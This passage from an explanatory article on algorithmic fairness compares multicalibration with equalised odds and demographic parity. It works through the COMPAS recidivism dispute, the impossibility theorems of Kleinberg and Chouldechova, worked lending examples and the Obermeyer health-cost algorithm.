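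Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, deliberately included much smaller groups. They trained neural networks to predict employment and income in ten US states for each of four years, which gave 80 tasks. The groups were disabled people, racial groups and the disabled members of each racial group, up to 81 in total. Up to 55 of these groups each made up 0.25% of the population or less.

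They held back a quarter of the training data for the 2017 algorithm and scored each method by the average of two percentages, the gain in accuracy (weighted equally between the two outcomes) and the reduction in the worst group's error. With all the groups included, the algorithm's average was 8.3% for employment and 9.9% for income. Accuracy fell by at most 1.25%, so the worst group's error must have fallen by roughly 17% and 20%. Training the network on blends of pairs of people, a technique called *mixup*, raised the averages to 10.4% and 11.6%.

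When disabled people were the only group, the algorithm lowered the combined score by 15.3% for employment and 17.8% for income, which means the group's error rose by about 30% and 35%. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the network was already better calibrated for this large and varied group, so a fixed adjustment to everyone's score increased the error. This explanation fits the results on tabular data with larger groups, where ordinary training left little to correct.

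The gains for tiny groups are harder to trust. The smallest group had about 30 members on average, split between training, validation and test data, and the researchers included any group with at least one disabled member in each part. The worst error among 81 groups may often come from a cell with only one or two people, so a 17% reduction could reflect only chance changes in a few people's scores.

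## Comparison with equalised odds

The best-known dispute between calibration and equal error rates concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused it of bias against black defendants. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the black defendants and 23.5% of the white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did face new charges, it had rated 28.0% of the black defendants and 47.7% of the white defendants as low risk. If Y = 1 stands for reoffending and D = 1 for a medium or high rating, the false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points and the true positive rates by 20, so COMPAS is far from satisfying equalised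 odds.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, flatly rejected the accusation in Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence was that a given score means much the same for black and white defendants. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, checked this on the same data. Of the defendants who scored 7, 60% of the white ones and 61% of the black ones reoffended. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published similar figures for the three risk categories:

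| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories, but merging them made the racial disparity smaller. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating with the merged categories, and three times as likely when only the "high" category was counted.

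Both sides' figures were correct. The defenders of COMPAS had shown approximate sufficiency, meaning that outcome rates were similar across groups at the same score. This differs from calibration because a COMPAS score of 7 does not stand for any particular probability. But converting each score to the matching probability would give a roughly calibrated predictor without changing the ratings, so the error rates would stay the same.

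### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no score could have satisfied both sides completely. Their theorem combines calibration in each group with two conditions on average scores. People with Y = 1 must have the same average score in every group (*balance for the positive class*), and so must people with Y = 0 (*balance for the negative class*).

Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members with Y = 1, and y the average score of its members with Y = 0. In a calibrated group, the scores in each cell add up to the number of people there with Y = 1. Adding up the cells shows that the group's average score equals its base rate:

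bx + (1 − b)y = b, or b(x − y − 1) + y = 0.

Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. If the base rates are b₁ and b₂, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

(b₁ − b₂)(x − y − 1) = 0.

When the base rates differ, x − y must be 1. Substituting this into the equation gives y = 0 and x = 1, so prediction is perfect. Everyone with Y = 1 scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Otherwise, all three conditions can be met only if the base rates are equal, and then giving everyone the base rate as a score meets them.

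In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, 56% of group A and 32% of group B would repay. The average scores are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of those who would repay (x) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Average score of those who would default (y) | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Without new information, the lender here can't combine calibration with either balance condition. Blurring group A's scores would lower x, but only to 0.56, when everyone in A has that same score. That is still above 0.50, the highest x can be in group B. Similarly, y is at least 0.36 in group A and at most 0.32 in group B.

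The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including when a judge estimates risks without a computer. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test for carriers must give skewed probabilities for at least one sex, or give one sex a higher average risk than the other among healthy people or among carriers.

### Error rates at one threshold

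Equalised odds usually applies to decisions, and for these a different result is more useful. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of people with D = 1 for whom Y = 1. For a lender, this is the share of accepted applicants who repay. In any group,

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

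This is simple counting. Out of N people, the true positives number N × b × (true positive rate). Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV turns them into the number of false positives, and dividing by N(1 − b), the number of people with Y = 0, gives the false positive rate. In the lending example, the PPV is 0.8 in both groups:

- Group A: 56/44 × 0.2/0.8 × 48/56 = 12/44, or 27.3%.
- Group B: 32/68 × 0.2/0.8 × 16/32 = 4/68, or 5.9%.

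If two groups have the same positive predictive value (a condition called *predictive parity*) but different base rates, they cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, except in trivial cases such as when a lender accepts only people who will repay.

The identity also helps explain the COMPAS figures. In ProPublica's full counts, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the PPV was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the true positive rates and 0.85 from the PPVs. The last factor is below 1 because the higher-risk label was slightly more precise for black defendants, which narrowed the gap a little.

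Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, so Chouldechova's result is not a restatement of the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. A calibrated score can satisfy equalised odds at one threshold even when base rates differ. In this invented example, the lender accepts everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 people score 0.80, 40 repay | 44 people score 0.73, 32 repay |
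| Refused | 50 people score 0.20, 10 would repay | 56 people score 0.14, 8 would repay |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |

Every score is right apart from rounding, and the error rates are equal. The groups differ in PPV, since 80% of the people accepted from group C repay, compared with 73% from group D. But the error rates are no longer equal if the lender raises the threshold to 0.75, because it then accepts nobody from group D and the same 50 people from group C. No imperfect calibrated score can have equal error rates at every threshold when base rates differ, because the average scores would then be equal too, and the theorem rules that out.

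### More groups, more conflicts

The proof uses only each group's own totals, so it applies to any two groups in a multicalibrated predictor's collection, including groups that overlap. A collection of 58 groups, like the one Cherian and Candès used for COMPAS, has 1,653 pairs, and the balance conditions must fail for every pair with different base rates unless prediction is perfect.

Adding groups to the collection can make multicalibration conflict with equalised odds. For example, the 1,000 applicants who all scored 0.6 had a repayment rate of 60% in group A, group B, urban areas and rural areas. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts them all, which trivially satisfies equalised odds. If the collection also includes the four intersections, the scores must change to 0.8 for urban A and rural B and to 0.4 for the other two. The lender now accepts everybody in urban A, including those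 who will default, and nobody in rural A, including those who would repay. The true positive rate and the false positive rate are therefore both 100% in urban A and 0% in rural A. The lender's mistakes fall from 400 to 300, and the error rates of A and B as whole groups remain equal.

Most such conflicts are harmless. Any fact that helps predict repayment, such as having savings, divides people into groups with different base rates. Hardly anyone thinks that people with and without savings should have equal error rates, so a lender can ignore the imbalance. The conflict matters for groups defined by race or sex, and for their intersections.

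Equal error rates in finer groups may not be desirable. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives an example in which the strongest university applicants in one population apply to study engineering, while the strongest in the population at large apply to study business. Even if the true chances of success are balanced between the two populations overall, forcing balance separately among engineering applicants and among business applicants would be unfair to qualified applicants in both populations.

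Multicalibration would also have exposed a problem with COMPAS that both sides in the dispute largely passed over. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A high-risk rating therefore indicated a lower chance of reoffending for women than for men, although the score was roughly calibrated by race. (Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.) Correcting this would lower women's scores, which would reduce both their false positive rate and their true positive rate. The result might be closer to equalised odds between the sexes or further from it, because multicalibration doesn't require these rates to be equal.

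### How much a tolerance helps

Real scores are calibrated only approximately, and an auditor might accept approximate balance as well. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conflict remains. They let each condition fail by a proportion ε and prove that either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or the average score of people with Y = 1 is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

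For ε = 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates of groups A and B differ by 0.24, which is more than f(ε), so people in these groups who would repay would need an average score of nearly 0.9. For ε = 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, which is more than 0.24, so the theorem no longer rules anything out in this example.

Their ε is a proportion, whereas the tolerance γ in multicalibration is a number of percentage points. The same algebra works for γ, which allows each group's average score to differ from its base rate by up to γ. If the groups are balanced exactly, this gives

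x − y ≥ 1 − 2γ/|b₁ − b₂|.

With γ = 0.05 and a difference of 0.24 in base rates, people who would repay must score at least 0.58 higher on average than people who would default. In the example, they score only 0.35 higher in group A and 0.26 higher in group B, and moving each score by 0.05 cannot raise either difference nearly enough.

When base rates are closer, the tolerance can hide the conflict. Suppose they are 51% and 39%, as in the COMPAS data, and people with Y = 1 score on average 0.3 higher than people with Y = 0 in both groups. Lowering every score in the first group by 0.042 and raising every score in the second by the same amount would balance the groups exactly. Both groups would still pass an audit with γ = 0.05, even though the first group's scores would all be too low and the second group's all too high. An auditor should therefore check the direction of the errors as well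 as their size.

### What equal error rates cost

Hardt and colleagues show how to turn existing decisions into decisions that satisfy equalised odds. The lender keeps its model and sets four probabilities of giving a loan, one each for high and low scorers in each group. For each group, the lender can achieve any pair of error rates inside a four-sided region. The region's corners are the error rates that result from accepting nobody, following the model, reversing the model's decisions and accepting everybody. The lender then solves a small linear programme to find the point in both groups' regions with the lowest expected loss.

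If a bad loan and a wrongly refused customer cost the same, the cheapest way to satisfy equalised odds gives groups A and B a true positive rate of 22/39 (56%) and a false positive rate of 7/39 (18%). The lender uses a lottery to refuse 34% of the people in group A who score 0.8 and to accept 13% of the people in group B who score 0.2. The table shows the expected numbers of people.

| | A, one threshold | A, equalised odds | B, one threshold | B, equalised odds |
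|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 39.5 | 20 | 30.3 |
| Accepted and repay | 48 | 31.6 | 16 | 18.1 |
| Accepted and default | 12 | 7.9 | 4 | 12.2 |
| Repayment rate of those accepted | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The total number of mistakes rises from 40 to about 58. In group A, about 16 more good borrowers are refused loans. In group B, only two more good borrowers get loans, along with eight people who will default. A default may harm the borrower as well as the lender.

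Equal opportunity, the looser rule that compares only people who would repay, results in slightly fewer mistakes (55) but helps nobody in this example. The way to meet it with the fewest mistakes is to leave group B as it was, with a true positive rate of 50%, and to refuse 25 of the high scorers in group A, 20 of whom would have repaid.

A lender with a finer range of scores could often do better than this. Hardt and colleagues note that equal opportunity then needs only a separate threshold for each group, though equalised odds may still need a lottery. Both rules would still treat some people with the same score differently because of their group.

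Chouldechova considers lowering COMPAS's false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate while keeping the same PPV for both groups. The tool would then have to rate about 70% of black reoffenders as low-risk, up from 28%. Chouldechova thinks it may be better in some cases to let the PPVs differ by using a different cut-off for each race. If black defendants had the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, about 70% of those rated higher-risk would reoffend, compared with 59% of white defendants with that rating. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the rating as more serious for a black defendant, and calibration is meant to remove that kind of incentive.

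### Why unequal error rates may be fair

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* defends calibration with a deliberately artificial example. A forecaster predicts the weather a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities, giving an 80% chance of rain each day in the first city and 20% in the second. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were as good as anyone could hope. They still violate balance, because sunny days had a forecast of 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that its sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's, and that the forecast hurt tourism.

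Nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones a year in advance, and a forecaster can't be accurate about a group that can only be identified afterwards. Nobody could have identified the 16 good borrowers in group B who score 0.2 in advance either, so their low scores don't show that the lender has treated group B with less care.

In the paper's other example, which is closer to real decisions, a genomics company predicts people's risk of genetic disorders. One of these is Tay–Sachs disease, which is rare in the general population but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Equalising error rates could mean lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi customers, which would leave them less well warned of a real danger. Multicalibration instead requires the company to predict accurately both among Ashkenazi Jews and among everyone else, even if this produces more false positives among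 the Ashkenazi. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) makes the same point about true positive rates, since an accurate model would be expected to have a lower rate for non-Jewish infants. It also reports a suggestion that estimating a risk should be separate from deciding what to do about it.

Error rates can also differ when base rates are the same. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay. In the first group, half the people score 0.9 and half score 0.1. In the second, half score 0.6 and half score 0.4. Each score is the correct probability of repayment, and the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. The true positive rate is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, and the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. These rates differ only because risk varies more within the first group.

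*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this the problem of *infra-marginality* and treats unequal error rates as an expected consequence of estimating each person's risk accurately when groups have different distributions of risk. Correcting for them often means overstating the risk of some safe people in one group and understating the risk of some dangerous people in another. This can harm people in both groups, as in the lending example, where the lender refuses good prospects in group A and lends to poor ones in group B.

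Talk of a "fairness tradeoff" usually assumes that calibration and equal false positive rates both capture something important. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) challenges that assumption in *Fairness in machine learning*, where he argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. If he is right, the impossibility theorem is much less troubling, because nothing of value is lost when false positive rates differ.

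### Why it may be fairer to equalise them

The weather example leaves out that a defendant, unlike a sunny day, suffers from a bad forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people with Y = 0 in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Someone who would not have reoffended spends time in jail because other people with similar records did reoffend. In Broward County, this kind of mistake was about twice as common for black defendants.

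Chouldechova puts a size on the harm. Suppose a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of two groups then differ by

(extra penalty) × (difference in false positive rates).

With ProPublica's rates and an extra penalty of ten months, black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of 2.1 months more than white defendants who would not. Differences in criminal record explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge. COMPAS does not ask about race, but one of its founders told ProPublica that an accurate score is hard to build without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness.

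Requiring equal error rates also protects people when scores are too coarse. A bank that scores everyone in a neighbourhood at the neighbourhood's average repayment rate can be perfectly calibrated by race and still refuse every good borrower there. The true positive rate in that neighbourhood is then zero, which an auditor would find by testing equalised odds across neighbourhoods. Multicalibration considerably weakens this argument for equalised odds, because it forces the bank to separate good borrowers from bad ones wherever its records and the chosen groups allow. It doesn't help good borrowers whom the bank can't identify from its records.

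Hardt and colleagues offer an argument from incentives that favours those borrowers. Under a single threshold, the 16 good borrowers in group B with low scores are refused loans because the lender cannot predict their repayment well enough. Equalised odds shifts some of the burden to the lender, which loses money on every high scorer it has to turn away in group A. The lender can recover this money by collecting information that predicts repayment better in group B. Perfect prediction always satisfies equalised odds, so the lender loses less by following the rule as its data improves. This argument seems persuasive for a bank that could obtain better data but has not tried. It is much weaker for Tay–Sachs or next year's weather, where the uncertainty may be nobody's fault. Until prediction improves, equalised odds also denies loans to some good borrowers in group A.

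An objection to equalised odds is that it departs from people's true chances. The 2017 multicalibration paper gives an imagined reply from supporters of equalised odds: "yes, and purposely so!" If past discrimination has lowered the salaries of a group's members, their true chances of repaying a mortgage are lower too, and a perfectly accurate score passes that disadvantage on. The paper accepts that preferential treatment may be right in such cases. It describes equalised odds as a form of "corrective discrimination" and suggests studying how to apply such corrections to a multicalibrated predictor. A lender that did so could see how far it was departing from each applicant's estimated risk.

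The choice between multicalibration and equalised odds depends heavily on what a mistake does to the person. A false positive for Tay–Sachs may lead to a further test, and Chouldechova notes that some risk tools are meant to give high-risk offenders extra help. In such cases, accurate scores seem to matter more than equal error rates. The argument for equalising error rates is strongest when a false positive means detention.

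Sometimes a court can make the mistake less harmful instead. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think it would be wrong to give black and white defendants of equal risk different scores, or to dismiss ProPublica's findings as unavoidable. They suggest that courts consider replacing money bail with something like electronic monitoring, so that nobody goes to jail unnecessarily. In Chouldechova's formula, this lowers the extra penalty without changing anyone's score or the error rates. If the extra penalty for a higher-risk rating were one month instead of ten, the average difference between black and white defendants who would not reoffend would fall from 2.1 months to about six days.

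## Comparison with demographic parity

Demographic parity compares only how often a lender accepts people from each group, so an auditor can check it without knowing who repaid. Multicalibration requires repayment data because it compares scores with outcomes. A lender can satisfy both, but when repayment rates differ between groups, it will usually have to treat people with the same score differently.

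### Average scores and selection rates

If scores are exactly calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, as in the proof of the impossibility theorem, so the averages can be equal only when the base rates are equal. In the example of 200 loan applicants, the averages are 0.56 in group A and 0.32 in group B. With a tolerance of γ, each average can differ from its group's base rate by up to γ, so equal averages are possible when the base rates differ by at most 2γ. Equal averages for groups A and B would require a tolerance of at least 0.12, with scores too low on average in A and too high in B.

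Average scores are relevant to parity because a group's average score equals its selection rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

E[f(X)] = ∫₀¹ Pr(f(X) > t) dt.

The selection rates of A and B must therefore differ by 0.24 on average over all thresholds. In the example, they differ by 0.4 at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 and are equal elsewhere, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. No calibrated score can satisfy parity at every threshold if base rates differ.

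Parity can still hold at one threshold. Suppose half of one group scores 0.8 and the other half 0.4, while half of a second group scores 0.6 and the other half 0.2. The base rates are 60% and 40%, but with a threshold of 0.5 the lender selects half of each group. At 0.7, it selects half of the first group and nobody from the second.

### What parity costs in the lending example

A lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts 60 people from group A and 20 from group B. To make the same 80 loans under demographic parity, it has to accept 40 from each. The best way is to choose 40 of the 60 high scorers in A by lottery, and to accept all 20 high scorers in B along with 20 of B's 80 low scorers.

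| | A, one threshold | A, parity | B, one threshold | B, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Accepted and repay | 48 | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| Accepted and default | 12 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Repayment rate of those accepted | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Expected repayments fall from 64 to 52. Group A receives 20 fewer loans, and 16 of the people who miss out would have repaid. Group B receives 20 more, but 16 of these borrowers default. Total mistakes rise from 40 to 64, compared with about 58 under equalised odds.

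Parity does not determine how many loans the lender makes. If a bad loan and a wrongly refused customer cost the same, accepting any number from 20 to 60 in each group results in 64 mistakes, because each extra high scorer accepted from A prevents 0.6 mistakes on average and each extra low scorer accepted from B adds 0.6. But if a default costs between one and four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender does best by accepting only 20 people from each group. Group B then gets the same loans as before, and 40 people in group A lose theirs. Someone who wants parity for group B's sake should therefore check the number of loans as well as the rates.

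Parity also differs from equalised odds. With 40 people accepted from each group, the true positive rate is 57% in A and 62.5% in B, and the false positive rate is 18% in A and 29% in B. For a group with base rate b,

selection rate = b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate).

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can be equal only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The lender would then be as likely to accept someone who will default as someone who will repay.

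This does not change the scores, which remain perfectly calibrated. The lender no longer applies a single threshold, because it now refuses some people in A who score 0.8 and lends to some people in B who score 0.2.

### Parity across many subgroups

For subgroups defined by protected attributes, Kearns and colleagues compare the selection rate of each subgroup G with that of the whole population and multiply the difference by the subgroup's size:

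Pr(X ∈ G) × |Pr(D = 1 | X ∈ G) − Pr(D = 1)| ≤ γ.

As with weighted calibration errors, small groups get little protection. With γ = 0.01, a lender that accepts half of all applicants could refuse every member of a group that makes up 2% of applicants and still meet the criterion.

Accurate scores can produce fairness gerrymandering, in which parity holds on single attributes but not at their intersections. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, a lender with scores calibrated on all four intersections and a threshold of 0.5 accepts only the urban members of A and the rural members of B. It accepts half of A, half of B, half of the urban applicants and half of the rural ones, so it satisfies parity on both attributes. But the selection rate at each intersection is either 0% or 100%, and each intersection's weighted violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

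Subgroup parity requires the lender to accept the same share of each intersection. Its best option is then to accept all 1,000 people, which raises its mistakes from 300 to 400.

Subgroup parity can conflict with accuracy because it limits how well anyone can guess the lender's *decision* from protected attributes. Suppose the lender accepts half of all applicants and some subgroup has a weighted violation of γ. Kearns and colleagues prove that either guessing "accepted" for that subgroup and "refused" for everyone else, or guessing the reverse, is right at least 1/2 + γ of the time. In the example, guessing that the lender accepts only the urban members of A is right 75% of the time.

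Multicalibration limits how well group membership and the score can predict the *error*, Y − f(X), whereas demographic parity limits how well group membership can predict the decision. The true probabilities always satisfy multicalibration. But when base rates differ, good decisions are often easy to predict from group membership, so they can violate parity. Requiring parity for another subgroup can never reduce the minimum number of mistakes the lender can achieve, and will often increase it.

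The learning method of Kearns and colleagues reflects this trade-off. It is a game in which a learner looks for classifiers with few mistakes and an auditor responds with the subgroup that has the largest fairness violation. The result is a random mixture of classifiers. On a crime dataset, the method roughly equalised false positive rates across every group that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes could define, while keeping some predictive value.

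### Selecting the wrong members of a group

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) objected that decisions can satisfy parity and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. In the lending example, the lender could accept 40 high scorers from group A and 40 low scorers from group B. The selection rates are equal, but only eight of the 40 borrowers from B repay, and the lender has refused all 20 of B's high scorers. It can then cite the 80% default rate as a reason not to lend to group B in future.

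Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also report a milder version in hiring, where some firms interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that people can hide discrimination behind several fairness criteria, but that parity makes this particularly easy.

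Ignorance can have a similar effect. Suppose, much as in the earlier example of university applicants, that the most talented students go into engineering in one group and into finance in the rest of the population. An employer that recruits only from finance, at equal rates from both groups, gets the less talented members of the first group. Its mistake is to ignore group membership. With a score for success in the job that was calibrated for each combination of group and subject, it could see that the first group's best candidates were in engineering.

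In another of their examples, an advertiser shows an advertisement equally often to two groups, but chooses people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are not in the other. Parity across subgroups would not necessarily prevent this, because Kearns and colleagues define subgroups by protected attributes alone, and interest in a product is not one of them.

These objections have less force against a lender that wants to be repaid. In *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) prove that under parity, a limited budget or both, some optimal rule never gives a lower scorer a better chance of acceptance than a higher scorer from the same group. The result requires that people with higher scores have higher outcome rates, and that the lender's loss function rewards accepting people who repay. *Fair Data Representation for Machine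 Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) likewise argues that choosing the most useful decisions that satisfy parity answers the main objections to parity.

A lender that wants to build a case against group B has no reason to follow such a rule, so an auditor of parity should also compare the scores of accepted and refused people within each group. This comparison is much more informative if the scores are multicalibrated, because without multicalibration a lender could hide good borrowers by giving everyone in the group the same score.

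### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Demographic parity has an advantage when the recorded outcomes are unreliable, because it does not use them. A multicalibrated score is fitted to those outcomes and reproduces any errors in them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* addresses only bias that enters when an algorithm learns from the data, not bias already in the data.

Suppose half of the patients in each of two groups are seriously ill, but doctors have recorded the illness for 90% of the sick patients in the first group and 60% in the second. The recorded rates are then 45% and 30%. A score that matches the recorded rates at every level passes a calibration audit in both groups, and adding more groups to the audit would not reveal the under-recording. If a hospital uses the score to fill a limited number of places in a treatment programme, the first group will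 probably get more than its fair share. Demographic parity would select the same proportion of each group, which is right here because the groups are equally ill. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity when flawed measurement makes the recorded outcome unreliable.

The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of illness. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, white patients are more likely to seek treatment because access to care is unequal, so they have higher costs than equally sick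 patients from racial minorities. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* adds that discrimination can affect a doctor's willingness to suggest treatment and a Black patient's trust in the doctor.

A score can be perfectly calibrated for cost and still understate how sick one group is. Suppose equally sick patients cost $10,000 a year in one group and $7,000 in the other. If a patient from each group has a predicted cost of $10,000, the patient from the second group is likely to be much sicker. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would not detect this problem.

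*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre. However, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, so the bias was probably not limited to that centre.

Demographic parity would not have been a good remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Parity would instead match that share to the Black share of all patients. If that were about 14%, as in the US population, Black patients would get fewer places than the biased algorithm gave them. Equal selection rates are wrong when one group is sicker than the other, and bad outcome data can hide that difference.

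Parity also does not correct the ranking within each group. If a hospital ranked Black patients by predicted cost and accepted those at the top, it might choose the people with the best access to care over the sickest. Even a hospital with good intentions can therefore select the wrong members of a group.

Better outcome data can fix both the ranking and the number of places for each group. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. A hospital could then multicalibrate the score against the new target. This target may still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because conditions must be diagnosed before they appear in the records. Test results collected from everyone would probably be better.

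Better data cannot help when injustice has changed the outcomes themselves, as when discrimination has lowered a group's salaries. Dwork and colleagues describe one philosophy behind affirmative action, which holds that measured merit may miss potential that "may be undeveloped because of unequal access to resources". On this view, an institution should treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group like the strongest members of the other group, even if their measured merit differs.

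Dwork and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that requires parity between the groups and similar treatment for similar people within each group. It departs from similar treatment across groups as little as possible. The argument seems stronger for university places than for loans, because a student may develop the missing potential after admission, whereas 16 of the 20 extra borrowers in the lending example default.

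### Adding parity to a multicalibrated score

A lender that wants parity can apply it to the decisions instead of building it into the score. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, show how to train one multicalibrated score and then adjust the decisions to satisfy parity or equalise error rates. The lender can later tighten, relax or drop the rule without retraining the model. It can also estimate in advance what it would lose by imposing parity, such as the 12 repayments in the lending example.

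Their method in effect sets a price for accepting members of each group. Accepting a person who scores v changes the expected number of mistakes by (1 − v) − v = 1 − 2v, so without prices the lender accepts everyone above 0.5. With prices, it accepts a person when

1 − 2v + (sum of the prices for the person's groups) < 0.

In the lending example, a price of 0.6 for group A and −0.6 for group B moves the thresholds to 0.8 and 0.2. Accepting and refusing applicants at these scores are equally good for the lender, so it can choose among them by lottery. It accepts 40 of the 60 high scorers in A, and all the high scorers plus 20 of the 80 low scorers in B.

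The adjustments also work when groups overlap, because a person's threshold depends on the sum of the adjustments for all their groups. With ten overlapping groups, the lender needs only ten adjustments, whereas setting a separate threshold for each combination of groups could require 1,024. Equalising false positive rates changes the threshold formula but still takes only one number per group.

To find each group's penalty, the algorithm starts with all penalties at zero and compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate. It raises the penalty for groups the lender selects too often, lowers it for those it selects too rarely, and repeats. The final rule picks at random from the rules produced along the way. The algorithm needs people's scores and group memberships but not their outcomes, so the lender can run it on new applicants whose loans have not yet come due.

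Since selection rates do not depend on outcomes, this procedure can achieve parity even with a badly calibrated score. Multicalibration matters for the accuracy of the resulting decisions. The theorem compares them with those of the best model, from a chosen class, that satisfies the same fairness rule. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove it for false positive rates and state that the proof can be adapted to parity. If the score's weighted calibration error is at most α, the share of mistakes exceeds that of the best fair model by at most

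5α + 4√α.

The predictions must be calibrated on the groups, on the people each comparison model accepts, and on the intersections of the two. When groups overlap, they must also be calibrated on the sets of people that the price-based thresholds select.

This bound is weak unless α is tiny. At α = 0.01 it is 0.45, which is almost useless for a yes-or-no decision. At α = 0.0001 it is about 0.04, but learning a multicalibrated predictor with an α that small takes around a trillion records, ignoring constant factors, even at the best possible rate. For 58 groups, the theorem would also require about 260 billion rounds of price changes.

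In practice, far fewer rounds were enough. Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on census data from Pennsylvania, with overlapping groups defined by race and gender. They started from a boosted-tree model and limited the differences in false positive rates, weighted by group size, to 0.01. After 2,000 rounds, the largest violation was 0.0098 and the decisions were wrong for 19.9% of people. Tightening the limit to 0.003 raised the error only modestly.

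They also applied the method to a logistic regression on the Adult census data and compared it with a popular alternative that retrains a model in every round. The method did better at some levels of fairness, but the alternative reached some levels that the method could not. The results show that adjusting decisions after training is fast and practical. However, neither starting model had been multicalibrated and both tests concerned false positive rates, so the results are not evidence that multicalibration makes parity easier to achieve.

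Hu and colleagues cover a wider range of goals. An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that a user can adapt to many different losses, and they extend the idea to losses combined with constraints, such as parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and a limited budget (for example, when a hospital has few places). The user treats each score as the person's true probability of the outcome, finds the best decisions that satisfy the constraints under that assumption, and applies those decisions to real people.

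For parity and the other fairness rules above, with common losses such as squared error, this requires only that the score be calibrated in each group and that its errors in each group be nearly uncorrelated with the decisions of every comparison model. The second condition is a form of multiaccuracy, and the two together are weaker than full multicalibration. If the calibration and multiaccuracy errors are each at most ε/6, the loss is at most ε above that of the best comparison model that satisfies the constraints, and each constraint is violated by at most ε.

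This theorem keeps the share of mistakes within 0.04 of the best fair model's with errors of up to about 0.003, while the bound of Globus-Harris and colleagues requires errors of about 0.0001. But Hu and colleagues assume that the groups do not overlap. A lender with overlapping groups would have to treat every combination as a separate group, and many of these would be too small for reliable estimates. Hu and colleagues' results are also purely theoretical.

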